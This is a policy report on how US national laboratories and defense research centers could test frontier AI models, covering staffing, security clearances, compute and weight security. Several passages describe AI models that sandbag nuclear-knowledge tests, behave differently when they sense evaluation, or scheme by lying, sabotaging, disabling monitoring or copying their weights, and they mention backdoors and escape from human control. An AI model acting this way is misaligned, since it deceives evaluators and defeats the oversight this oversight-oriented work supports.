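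Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to try to measure how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The pseudonymous critic cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about whether those choices made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

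Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's bad behavior as important evidence that something is wrong, even when the model believed it was in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 had poor grounds for this belief and was dealing with real people.

The aide was right that outside testers and AISI are ahead in testing for deception, but the weapons laboratories can't ignore it entirely. A model could deliberately fail a test of nuclear knowledge to appear harmless, and physicists who graded only its answers would conclude that it knew very little.

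### Adding these tests to defense testing

Companies also build special versions of their models for the military that run on classified networks, where independent researchers cannot examine them (Pistillo and Stix, 2025). The memorandum *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* drew on Apollo Research's experience of testing models for deception and recommended that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do such testing themselves.

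Existing defense policy requires AI to be reliable and "governable", meaning that people can switch it off if it misbehaves. Pistillo and Stix proposed two kinds of test to give these words practical meaning. Scheming evaluations look for a model that pursues its own goals while hiding them, for example by lying, sabotaging a task, disabling its monitoring or copying its weights elsewhere. Control evaluations check whether the safeguards around a model would stop it even if it were scheming. Both would fit into the department's usual sequence for testing equipment:

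1. Before testing starts, the agency writes down how many failures it will accept, how many tests it will run and what access the testers need. For combat uses, the acceptable number might be zero.
2. Testers run both kinds of evaluation in a controlled environment.
3. If the model does well enough, they repeat the evaluations in realistic conditions, beginning with low-stakes, unclassified work such as processing documents.
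4. If the model does something suspicious, testers return it to the controlled environment. They could save the exact situation and run it thousands of times to see what the model might have done next.
5. The agency compares the results with the limits it set at the start.

Pistillo and Stix also wanted the agency to write these limits into its contracts for prototypes, so that a company whose model failed would not win the larger production contract. This may be the most useful part of the plan because it gives the company a financial reason to fix the problem. They add in a footnote that similar advice could apply to the Energy Department, which has the same contracting power.

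In the memorandum, Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that existing evaluations can show that a model is unreliable but not that it is reliable, so they compare the process to a background check. They also acknowledge that no one can yet say precisely how much scheming is too much. Apollo would presumably gain work if agencies adopted the plan, but the argument about classified models holds regardless.

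The aide's division therefore doesn't work for models on classified networks, where the people who know how to test for deception may not be allowed access. The easiest solution is for Apollo or AISI to teach a Defense center how to build the tests, most of which can be built without classified information, and for the center's cleared staff to run them on the classified version of the model. This would be the reverse of the NNSA's work with Anthropic, in which the government had the knowledge and the company ran the system.

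### Automated AI research

No laboratory or center is obviously suited to judge whether AI is speeding up AI development. The most important evidence is in the companies' internal records of experiments, computing and staff time. METR saw some of this evidence at Anthropic only because the company agreed.

Cantwell's framework would help a little. It would require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. Models that could bypass safety controls by improving themselves would also face closer review. Officials would learn about incidents this way, but they would also need regular data to measure a gradual acceleration.

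METR is currently well ahead of the Energy Department's laboratories in measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, but the department could contribute indirectly. It has promised to double the productivity of American science with AI, and will need some way to tell whether it has succeeded. If its laboratories find a good way to measure how much AI speeds up physics or chemistry, METR could try the same method on AI research.

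### Rules that limit new work

Even a laboratory with the right skills may face limits on taking a new customer. The Energy Department conducts an in-depth review before an Office of Science laboratory, such as Oak Ridge or Argonne, takes on outside work above a certain level. Gallo puts this level at "20% above" the laboratory's operating budget. The figure is probably meant to be 20% of the budget, because the literal reading would allow a laboratory to do more work for outsiders than for the department. The source is a 1995 report, and the rule may have changed since.

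On the stricter reading, the limit would leave plenty of room for an evaluation program. Oak Ridge spent about $2.1 billion on federally funded research in fiscal 2024, so a 20% limit would be roughly $420 million. A program at the top of Liu's estimate, $50 million a year, would use 12% of that. The review would be an obstacle only at a laboratory that already did a great deal of outside work. As Gallo describes it, the rule also doesn't cover the three weapons laboratories, which belong to the NNSA. Sandia's research for the Defense Department alone equals more than a third of its research for the Energy Department.

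The yearly cap on staff-years at Defense centers, which the Pentagon divides among them, is a more serious constraint. Liu's plan would need less than 1% of the total, but demand already exceeds the cap. Each staff-year spent testing a model therefore has to come from another defense project, and the office that loses its project will complain. The cap is partly meant to force such choices, although the Defense Business Board said it was unclear how carefully the Pentagon makes them.

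### Mission creep

Both limits are meant to restrain mission creep, whether into new subjects or to new customers. Critics say that FFRDCs exist to meet a special need and should not look for other work once they have met it. A vague mission also makes it hard to tell which jobs belong with private firms. In its 1995 report, a task force on the future of the Energy Department's laboratories accepted that the laboratories could apply their skills to new problems, but warned that this should not be "a license to expand" into fields where others were already doing good work.

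Defenders reply that the laboratories do things nobody else can. Even the Professional Services Council, whose members compete with FFRDCs, has acknowledged that FFRDCs have laboratories and test facilities that private contractors lack. Laboratories have also sometimes succeeded in subjects new to them. The Energy Department counts early work on the Human Genome Project among its achievements, and a narrow view of a nuclear laboratory's mission might have ruled that work out.

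The strength of the complaint depends on the risk. It has little force for nuclear weapons or the grid, where testing AI protects things the laboratories already look after and private firms can't easily replace the laboratories. It is much stronger for deception, because Apollo and METR already test for it and a laboratory would have to catch up at public expense. The exception is a classified model that outside testers can't access.

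The greater danger for AI testing may be that a laboratory accepts the work and then neglects it in favor of its main mission. Critics tend to focus instead on the business that private firms lose.

### Does the Genesis Mission help or hurt?

The Genesis Mission is currently the biggest competitor for the laboratories' AI staff. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, on top of the companies' pledges, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). But its director, Energy Under Secretary Darío Gil, says it is "limited by funding". Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide up to about $468 million for Genesis work in 2027, but Congress had not passed a final bill by late November.

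The program funds science projects, and their teams will be judged on their scientific results. It had 297 projects by the end of its first year. National laboratories lead 87 of the first 278, and the largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026). In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million. One will fund a simulated copy of a fusion device, and another will fund a shared AI system for running particle accelerators (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super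 Intelligence*, 2026).

There is no public evidence that Genesis has taken staff from testing models, but it could easily take money from that work. Most of its early funding came from the department's regular budget or the laboratories' internal research funds, according to IFP, a think tank. Los Alamos used one such internal fund to pay for its biology study with OpenAI. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Still, total federal research funding is set to decline in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A program that the president launched will probably survive the decline better than a small testing group that no public order requires.

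On the other hand, Genesis should teach many scientists how to get good work out of a model, which is most of what elicitation involves. The department has also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). One of the 26 Genesis challenges, on speeding up safety paperwork in the nuclear enterprise, calls for "verification and testing harnesses for AI outputs". People who build those will learn to catch a model's errors, but not necessarily to catch a model that is hiding something, because a scientist who wants an agent to finish an experiment has little reason to test whether it would cheat if given the chance.

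Genesis could also give testers badly needed evidence of how agents behave during real work, when they should have less reason to suspect a test. If every team had to log each time an agent invented a result or used a system without permission, evaluators could compare that record with the same model's behavior in tests, at very little cost. The department could also set aside a small share of the money for testing. One percent of the Senate's figure would be about $4.7 million, nearly half of CAISI's annual budget.

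### A separate unit at the weapons laboratories

Some people at Los Alamos think the laboratories need to change before they can do much of this. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argued that "legacy workflows and processes" are holding back the NNSA's laboratories. They proposed a dedicated organization inside the laboratories to quickly try out new ways of working with AI. It would be protected from the usual pressures but closely tied to the mission.

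It would go with an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing system on which AI agents would work on military problems. Generous and colleagues assume that other countries will have agents try thousands of ideas for new weapons, since each attempt is cheap and only one has to succeed. They argue that American officials can't predict what such a search would find unless the United States runs one itself. The results would serve as "national security evaluations", an early warning of what powerful models make possible.

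These evaluations would differ from most CAISI or AISI tests. An uplift study measures how much a model helps a novice, while the factory would show what thousands of agents could do for a government with a supercomputer. Few institutions besides the weapons laboratories could judge the results, so the work fits their mission well. It would also be dangerous, because a successful search would produce a new weapon design that someone could steal.

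Generous and colleagues would also go beyond weapons. They want the country to monitor for AI that has escaped human control, study such systems on a machine cut off from outside networks, and prepare teams to respond if one escapes. They see this as adding to what the companies do. Their position usefully corrects the aide's division, since a model that nobody can switch off would be a national security problem no matter who had tested it. But Los Alamos still lacks the skills to run the tests, and it would do better to borrow them.

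The paper has some weaknesses as a plan for testing. Its main aim is to get the laboratories to use AI faster, and nearly every part of the laboratory would depend on the new computing system. The same unit would be promoting the models and looking for their faults. Generous and colleagues also work at, or are affiliated with, a laboratory that would benefit from the investment. Their complaint about old procedures is more convincing, though, because it reflects badly on their own institution. A laboratory that adopted the proposal should keep its evaluators in a separate group.

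## Whether the laboratories and centers can hire and keep AI evaluators

A laboratory wouldn't need many evaluators. Liu's plan for Defense centers would take 20 to 30 staff-years annually. Even if the national laboratories tested for several other risks, they would probably need only dozens, a tiny share of their technical staff.

There seems to be no public count of the people in the United States who can evaluate frontier AI. Total staff numbers don't help much, because a laboratory may have many people who use machine learning to study fusion or materials but few who have tried to elicit a language model's full capabilities. People who can do that and also hold a security clearance are rarer still.

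### What contractors can pay

An FFRDC's operator can choose staff and set salaries largely under its own rules, while CAISI has to follow federal ones. The General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, caps salaries at $197,200 in 2026.

The government still reimburses the operator only for pay it considers reasonable for the work, and federal law caps how much of any one employee's pay it will cover. The cap has recently been above $600,000 a year, and agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists and other specialists. An operator that wanted to pay more would have to use other funds.

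Sponsors also restrict hiring indirectly. If a manager at a Defense center hires five evaluators before the sponsor has approved a project for them, the center has no obvious way to charge for their time. The annual cap on staff-years limits hiring further. Gallo explains that the purchasing rules encourage long contracts partly because stability helps a center attract good people. But Congress provides most of the money one year at a time, so a five-year agreement doesn't guarantee an evaluator five years of work.

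### How large the pay gap is

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the cap on most government workers' pay, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. The table converts those multiples to dollars using the 2026 cap. It also includes one figure from AISI's 2025 job advertisements and one from a Sandia National Laboratories job posting, *Cleared Early Career Operations Information Management Professional* (2026).

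| Job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Most US federal employees | Up to $197,200 |
| Technical staff at AISI | Up to £145,000 (about $190,000) |
| Early-career information manager at Sandia's California site | $76,000 to $146,900 |
| New PhD at an AI company | Often about $394,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | $986,000 or more |

The company figures are for total compensation, which usually includes stock, so they aren't strictly comparable with the federal and Sandia salaries. The Sandia job also isn't in machine learning, and a researcher in that field would presumably earn more. Still, the top of Sandia's range is less than 40% of what a new PhD often gets from an AI company.

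Britain's AISI pays no more than a US agency could, yet it is a leader in testing whether models deceive people, which suggests that pay isn't decisive. The comparison is imperfect because London salaries are generally lower than San Francisco's. But CAISI's small budget and frequent changes of director may hurt its recruiting at least as much as the pay cap does.

A center could also afford to close much of the pay gap for a small team. Twenty evaluators at twice the federal cap would cost about $7.9 million a year, and five senior researchers at five times the cap would add $4.9 million. The total of $12.8 million, before benefits and overhead, is more than CAISI's budget but less than the $20 million to $50 million a year that Liu's plan would cost to run. The senior salaries would exceed the reimbursement limit, so the sponsor would have to grant an exception to cover them in full. Physicists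 who have worked at a laboratory for 20 years might also resent a new colleague who earns twice as much.

Some top researchers also hold shares in private companies, which the federation notes makes it harder for the government to employ them. Employing them at an FFRDC wouldn't solve this, because an evaluator who owned part of Anthropic couldn't credibly test Claude or its rivals. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell.

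### How someone gets a clearance

Many evaluations need no clearance. For tests that use secret information, an evaluator at an Energy Department laboratory would go through these steps:

1. **Justification.** The laboratory documents why the job needs a clearance, and at which level. The department's L clearance is roughly equivalent to the military's Secret level and its Q clearance to Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). Someone judging a model's answers about weapon design would normally need a Q.
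2. **The laboratory's own checks.** Sandia reviews the background of every new employee, even those who won't need a clearance, and tests clearance applicants for drugs (Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*). Applicants must be US citizens, as Los Alamos National Laboratory tells candidates.
3. **Investigation.** Federal investigators check records and interview people about the applicant's character, loyalty, past homes, jobs and education, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*.
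4. **Decision.** Officials weigh what the investigators found. They rarely refuse. The director of the Pentagon office that hears contractors' appeals said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).
5. **Briefing.** The new holder signs a nondisclosure agreement and attends a security briefing. Automated checks of government and commercial records then continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

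Rules on when employees can hold security clearances could be a serious obstacle to standing capacity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Security Clearances* (2025) bars employees from holding a clearance "in anticipation of unspecified classified work" or to create a pool of cleared employees. Berkeley does no classified work on its own site, but its policy carries out a department-wide order, so other laboratories may well have similar rules.

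A laboratory therefore probably couldn't get clearances for 20 machine-learning engineers just in case they were needed later. But Berkeley accepts assignment to a national security project as a valid reason for a clearance. The engineers should qualify if the department assigned them to a permanent testing program, though the program and its funding would have to be in place first.

### How long clearances take

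In 2025, initial Top Secret-level clearances for Energy Department contractors averaged 187 days in one month and 153 in another, according to figures presented to the Information Security Oversight Office's committee. Secret-level clearances averaged about 100 days. These averages exclude the slowest 10% of cases.

The wait is longer for defense contractors such as MITRE. ClearanceJobs reported that the latest average for an initial Top Secret clearance is 243 days, with 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. The Defense Department now counts every case in its averages, so some of the difference from the Energy Department comes from how the averages are calculated.

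All these figures are rough. GAO found errors in official clearance data, including the Energy Department's, and found that the government's definition leaves out some of the time spent starting a case.

Waits could also get longer. The agency that does most background investigations had cut the average time for high-risk cases, including Top Secret ones, from 157 days to 60. But its unfinished investigations increased from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* (2026). The council, which oversees reform of government vetting, attributed the increase to more alerts from the automated checks and a surge of requests from the military and other agencies.

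AI evaluators would add little to the security clearance workload. The Energy Department's contractors received about 9,300 initial Top Secret-level clearance decisions in 2025, and 30 evaluators would be about 0.3% of that. The department could reasonably ask for priority for such a small group.

### Starting before the clearance arrives

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through government vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter. Access to secrets still requires at least an interim clearance.

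Berkeley may request an interim clearance when the work is critical to its mission, but other sites may not accept it. Sandia National Laboratories' *New Mexico Clearance Transfer Information*, instructions for visitors to a September 2026 workshop, states that the laboratory will not accept interim Secret or Top Secret clearances. Visitors with full military clearances also needed an extra designation to see Restricted Data. A laboratory planning to test AI on nuclear topics should assume that each evaluator will need a full clearance.

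Foreign nationals can't get a clearance at all, however long they wait. They are a large share of AI researchers in the United States, so the citizenship rule excludes many people with the right skills. They could still work on the unclassified part of a program, for example by writing the software that runs a test, trying it out with harmless questions, and handing it to cleared colleagues who add the classified ones. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that much of the security testing it wants from a national AI laboratory could happen without classified information.

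### When a recruit could join a classified test

Suppose a laboratory hires a machine-learning engineer, a US citizen with no clearance, on December 5, 2026. The table assumes one month for the laboratory to finish its own checks and submit the clearance request, and two weeks after the clearance arrives for the engineer to attend briefings and learn the secret part of the test.

| | Energy laboratory, shorter wait | Energy laboratory, longer wait | Defense center |
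|---|---|---|---|
| Request submitted | January 5, 2027 | January 5, 2027 | January 5, 2027 |
| Time to clear | 153 days | 187 days | 243 days |
| Clearance granted | June 7 | July 11 | September 5 |
| Joins a classified test | Late June | Late July | Mid-September |

A whole team would probably take longer than the average. The Energy Department's figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If a laboratory hires five people, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one will be in that tenth.

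The alternative is to train someone who is already cleared. A weapons physicist with a Q clearance could start in December but would have to learn to evaluate language models. A physicist who writes code every day might need three months to run an existing test under supervision, and perhaps a year to become good at drawing out a model's full ability. Both times are guesses, and they depend heavily on having an experienced evaluator to learn from. If they are right, the physicist could help run a classified test in March, three to four months before the new engineer could. But if the physicist worked alone, the laboratory might spend most of 2027 underestimating what models can do.

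The best approach is to use both the physicist and the engineer. The physicist could write questions and grade answers from the start, which requires no machine-learning skill, while the engineer built the software on unclassified computers and taught the physicist to use it. By the time the clearance arrived, the two would have rehearsed the whole test with harmless questions.

An engineer with both the skills and a clearance could start even sooner, joining a classified test in January. According to the council's figures, moving an already vetted worker between parts of the Defense Department takes about two days, and Berkeley asks for 30 days' notice of a transfer. A laboratory that wants to evaluate models in the first half of 2027 will therefore have to recruit mainly from people who already have clearances, and the Genesis Mission needs many of the same people.

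Keeping evaluators may also be difficult. The companies that signed agreements in May to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks will also want cleared engineers, and can pay them far more. A laboratory could spend half a year getting a recruit cleared and then lose that person to a company whose models the laboratory tests.

### Staff losses since 2025

MITRE has had the clearest losses. In April 2025 it announced it would lay off 442 people in Virginia after the Trump administration canceled more than $28 million in contracts (JoJack, 2025, *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*). The cancellations were part of the administration's cost-cutting drive, known as DOGE. The canceled contracts come to only about $63,000 per job, so MITRE may have expected to lose more work later.

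Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025) listed layoff notices from 13 contractors in Virginia and Maryland. MITRE's was the second largest, covering 442 people. The notices don't show how many of them worked on AI, or whether they worked for one of MITRE's FFRDCs.

Later cuts may have been much deeper. An anonymous reviewer on the jobs site Glassdoor wrote in November 2025 that MITRE had cut over 35% of its staff in 11 months. The figure is unreliable because nobody has confirmed it and unhappy employees are more likely to write reviews. In a more positive review from May 2026, another anonymous employee praised the work but mentioned "funding challenges" and sometimes having to search for projects (Glassdoor's *Company is going under* (2025)). If that is typical, some of MITRE's engineers might welcome a steady testing program.

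The known losses at the NNSA are among federal employees. In May 2025, fewer than 1,900 of them oversaw more than 60,000 contractors, or about one for every 32, according to the Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries* (2025). *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026), which draws on a GAO report, reports that by October 2026 the agency had lost more federal employees than it had recently gained and had reduced its oversight of nuclear material security.

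These cuts came while the NNSA had its largest workload since the Cold War, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*. AI testing would have to compete for the remaining staff with a weapons program worth about $200 billion over two decades.

Contractors run the laboratories and employ most of the scientists, so losing federal staff doesn't directly reduce the number of weapons designers. But Anthropic attributed the red-teaming of Claude to NNSA staff. Federal officials would also have to approve a testing program and check the contractor's work. A laboratory with enough evaluators might still wait months for an overworked official to approve a project.

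GAO had already raised a related concern in February 2025, when it wrote that "attention is needed to improve workforce planning", along with project management and the monitoring of construction costs. The passage, quoted by Gallo, comes from an update on the department's contract management, which GAO has considered at high risk of waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. Since 2009, GAO has focused on major contracts and projects at the NNSA and the office that cleans up nuclear sites. The warning was about managing large contracts, not AI, but a department that has trouble planning its workforce for familiar construction projects may find it harder to plan for a new field where the necessary skills change every year.

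The signs are better for contractors. Initial Top Secret-level decisions for the Energy Department's contractors rose 47%, from 1,860 in the first quarter of 2025 to 2,741 in the last. Secret-level decisions fell from 587 to 410, but the combined total still rose 29%. This suggests that the laboratories and other contractor-run sites kept hiring for classified work, but almost half of the last quarter's Top Secret decisions came in December, when officials may have been clearing a backlog. The figures also include weapons plants and cleanup sites, and don't show how many of the new clearance holders know machine learning.

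### Does interesting work make up for lower pay?

The Federation of American Scientists expects that important problems and the freedom to publish would draw some researchers to an FFRDC despite the lower pay. That is plausible for open research on how to measure AI, but less convincing for classified tests. An evaluator who found that a model could improve a weapon design couldn't publish the result, present it at a conference or describe it to a future employer. In a field that moves this fast, someone who couldn't show any of their work from the past three years might struggle to get another research job. Secrecy therefore weakens the federation's argument most for testing AI models for nuclear risks, where the laboratories are hardest to replace.

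The weapons laboratories have recruited physicists under similar restrictions for 80 years, which shows that some scientists will accept them. But machine-learning researchers have many more employers to choose from than people who want to design nuclear weapons. METR, for example, offers similar work on important questions, and its staff can usually publish at least part of what they find.

Researchers at AI companies already work under commercial secrecy, so moving to a classified program may reduce their freedom less than it first appears. At the federal pay cap, however, a senior researcher would give up at least 80% of their income. Some will accept that because they think the work is important, and a program that needs only 20 or 30 people doesn't have to persuade many.

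A laboratory could make the job more attractive by letting evaluators spend half their time on research they can publish, such as work on better ways to elicit a model's abilities. This would also keep their skills current. But it would double the number of people required, so a center would need 40 to 60 evaluators to supply the 20 to 30 staff-years in Liu's estimate.

The laboratories and centers could also borrow researchers from companies or universities for a fixed term. The clearance process makes short terms wasteful for classified tests. If a visitor has to wait seven months to join one, the wait takes up 29% of a two-year appointment but only 19% of a three-year one. A visitor could be useful on unclassified tests almost immediately, so even a one-year term might be worthwhile for that work.

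## What supercomputers and classified facilities add

The Energy Department's laboratories can offer a secure place to run a company's model on secret questions, which is scarcer than fast computers. Supporters of testing AI there cite the laboratories' supercomputers, which are among the world's fastest. But testing a model takes far less computing than training one, and in many tests most of the computing happens on the developer's servers.

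### Three ways to work with a model

| | Through the developer's servers | With the weights on government computers | Training a model for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips the government needs | None | Dozens to hundreds | Hundreds to thousands |
| What it allows | Most tests of ability and behavior | Secret questions, and changes to the model that the developer can't see | Experiments on the tests themselves |
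| Main drawback | The questions leave the building | The government has to guard the weights | The results may not apply to a company's larger model |

Evaluators who use the developer's servers still need some ordinary computers. For example, if they test whether an AI agent can break into a simulated company's network, they have to run that network and keep it cut off from the internet.

A developer can let outsiders retrain a model or study its internal activity without giving them the weights. The government's main reason to hold the weights itself is therefore to test the model on questions that must stay secret.

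The Federation of American Scientists suggests that its proposed AI laboratory might also build small models from scratch. Researchers could train one with a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes it misbehave, and see whether evaluators who don't know the phrase can find it. That would be a good test of the evaluators' methods, and it wouldn't require a frontier model.

### What one evaluation costs to run

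Developers charge for models by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. The table shows the estimated cost of running a large set of tests once. All the inputs are assumptions, including the price, which is a round figure for an expensive model.

| | Short questions | Long tasks for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 5,000 | 200 |
| Attempts at each | 10 | 10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 5,000 | 5 million |
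| Total tokens | 250 million | 10 billion |
| Cost at $10 per million tokens | $2,500 | $100,000 |

Evaluators rerun the tests as they improve the prompts and tools. Five full rounds would cost about $510,000, and using another model to grade the results might add a tenth, bringing the total to roughly $560,000. At that rate, the 15 to 30 evaluations a year in Liu's plan for the Defense centers would cost $8 million to $17 million. The lower figure fits the federation's estimate that evaluation takes "millions of dollars a year in compute".

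The agent tasks account for almost all of the cost. If each attempt took 50 million tokens, as a task lasting several days might, one evaluation would cost about $5.5 million. With the original figures, evaluators could cut the cost to about $160,000 by improving their prompts on a tenth of the tasks and running the full set only once.

The same work would take a laboratory's supercomputer less than a day. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has more than 4,000 AI chips and can do up to 40 billion billion simple operations a second when running a model. If the model needs a trillion operations per token, and Lux runs at only 5% of its top speed because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data, it would process the 56 billion tokens in about eight hours. Thirty such evaluations would use less than 3% of Lux's time in a year.

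A hundred of Lux's chips could do one evaluation in 13 days, within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. But training a model at the S. 2938 threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take all of Lux more than five months at 35% of its top training speed.

So evaluators don't need a supercomputer. They need perhaps a hundred chips that nobody else can claim when a new model arrives.

### The laboratories' machines and who gets to use them

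Lux, the first supercomputer for the Genesis Mission, was running by November 20, according to Amir's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). The program's funded projects were due to start using it in October, and a larger machine called Discovery will follow in 2028, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux becomes the first Genesis Mission supercomputer*.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes plans for two more supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. NNSA (2026) plans two machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, to run both conventional simulations and AI agents.

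| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Status in early December 2026 | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 | Moved to a classified network in 2025 | The three weapons laboratories |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 | Running | Genesis Mission projects |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 | Due in 2026, with no public sign that it is running | Energy Department researchers |
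| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 | Announced | Energy Department researchers |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Not announced | Full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028 | Los Alamos scientists and engineers |

Plans for Solstice, the largest of these systems, are the least certain. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has written that it is unclear who is paying for Solstice, where it will be, or what research it is for.

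None of these machines has a publicly announced share set aside for evaluating frontier models, so an evaluation program would have to wait behind fusion researchers and weapons scientists. But the practical obstacle to reserving capacity is small. Oak Ridge already warns Lux's users that some of its chips may be unavailable because they run permanent services, and the department could reserve a hundred chips for evaluators in the same way.

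Sharing a supercomputer could also distort evaluations of AI agents. *SC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a Harvard study in which agents on shared supercomputers ran file-handling commands 49 times as often as people did, which can slow the machine for everyone. If administrators responded by limiting an agent during an evaluation, its score would drop for reasons unrelated to its ability.

Lockwood found that some of the most sophisticated supercomputing centers were the least prepared for agents, and that none seemed as ready as industry. He works for a company that sells data storage to such centers, and he was describing the whole field, not only the Energy Department's laboratories. Still, a laboratory's experience with physics simulations may not have prepared it to test agents.

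### OpenAI's models on a classified machine

The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos shows that a laboratory can run a company's model on a classified network. The laboratory installed Venado in 2024 and used it for about a year for unclassified research on subjects such as new materials and the power grid. It moved the machine to a secure network in early 2025, as it had always planned. According to the Department of Energy, by August 28, 2025, Venado was running OpenAI's latest o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering.

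The models run on Venado's own chips, so a copy of the weights has to be on the machine. OpenAI was evidently willing to place its weights inside a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the two sides solved the engineering problems. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia can also use the models. The planned work includes studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", which might involve some testing of AI.

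But the announcement is weak evidence that the laboratory can keep weights safe. The department has not explained who can copy the files, whether they are encrypted while the model runs, or how OpenAI would find out about a theft. The public could already use these models, so a leak would have harmed OpenAI less than the leak of an unreleased model. A developer sharing a model's weights shortly before release would want much more detail about these protections.

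Venado also shows how easily a classified copy of a model can become outdated. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, three weeks before the announcement. An older model is adequate for scientists studying plutonium, but not for evaluators who are supposed to test new models before release.

### What secrecy makes possible, and what it costs

On a classified machine, evaluators can put secrets into the prompts. This matters because a question can reveal as much as an answer. If a physicist asks a model to choose among three ways of solving a weapons problem, anyone who sees the question learns that at least one is probably worth trying. The evaluators can also store a full answer key on the machine and have another model use it to grade thousands of answers. They can keep a complete record of each conversation, so cleared colleagues can later check why an answer received its grade.

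Isolation also keeps an agent from attacking third parties during a test, but an unclassified machine with no outside connection would do that just as well.

Evaluators can test a model on some secret subjects without having its weights. If the questions are safe to reveal and only the assessment of the answers is secret, they can question the model on the developer's servers and take the answers to a classified room, where specialists grade them.

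When the government does need its own copy of the model, evaluation takes longer because each new version, along with any new software that the agents use, has to pass security checks and be installed. If this takes three weeks and the developer plans to release the model in six, only three weeks are left for testing. Developers also often change a model late in its development, so the version on the classified machine may not be the one that the public gets.

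Fewer people can take part in classified evaluations, too. A new evaluator can wait five to eight months for a clearance, and most of the developer's engineers have none. If a cleared physicist gets a dangerous answer from the model, the engineers who could fix the model may not be allowed to see that answer. The NNSA addressed this problem with Anthropic by writing a list of warning signs that it could share, but preparing the list took a year of red-teaming.

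An isolated copy can also give misleading results. It can't search the web, so it may do worse than the same model would for an ordinary user. It also lacks any safeguards that run on the developer's servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Evaluators would therefore learn more about the model than about the product that people will use.

Finally, outsiders can't check the results of classified studies. Los Alamos published its biology study with OpenAI, so readers could see that the laboratory's summary exaggerated the findings. If the study had been classified, they would have had only the summary.

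Nextgov/FCW reported in May that CAISI would test the models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments. NIST said only that the agreements support such testing. NIST's version makes more sense as a policy, because it would be wasteful to test a model's software skills in a secure room when the questions contain no secrets.

### Does a laboratory make the weights safer?

Each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. Suppose a spy agency has a 3% chance of stealing a model from its developer in a given year and a 1% chance of stealing it from a laboratory. Keeping a copy at the laboratory for a year raises the total risk from 3% to about 4%, even though the laboratory is more secure than the developer.

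The easiest remedy is to hold the copy for less time. If the laboratory deletes the weights after 30 days, the copy adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of theft. The laboratory would still have to keep some older models to compare scores, but those are less valuable to a thief.

The percentages are invented because nobody has the data to estimate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, although attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways. Some companies have promised to protect their weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitments.

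The laboratories could reduce the risk of theft more directly if developers moved their own work into facilities of the same standard. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. At SL-5, the highest level on the RAND security scale it uses, a company could withstand a foreign government with a billion-dollar budget. The paper estimates that a company could reach SL-3 in about a year and SL-4 in two to three years with its own money, but SL-5 would take at least five years and help from national security agencies.

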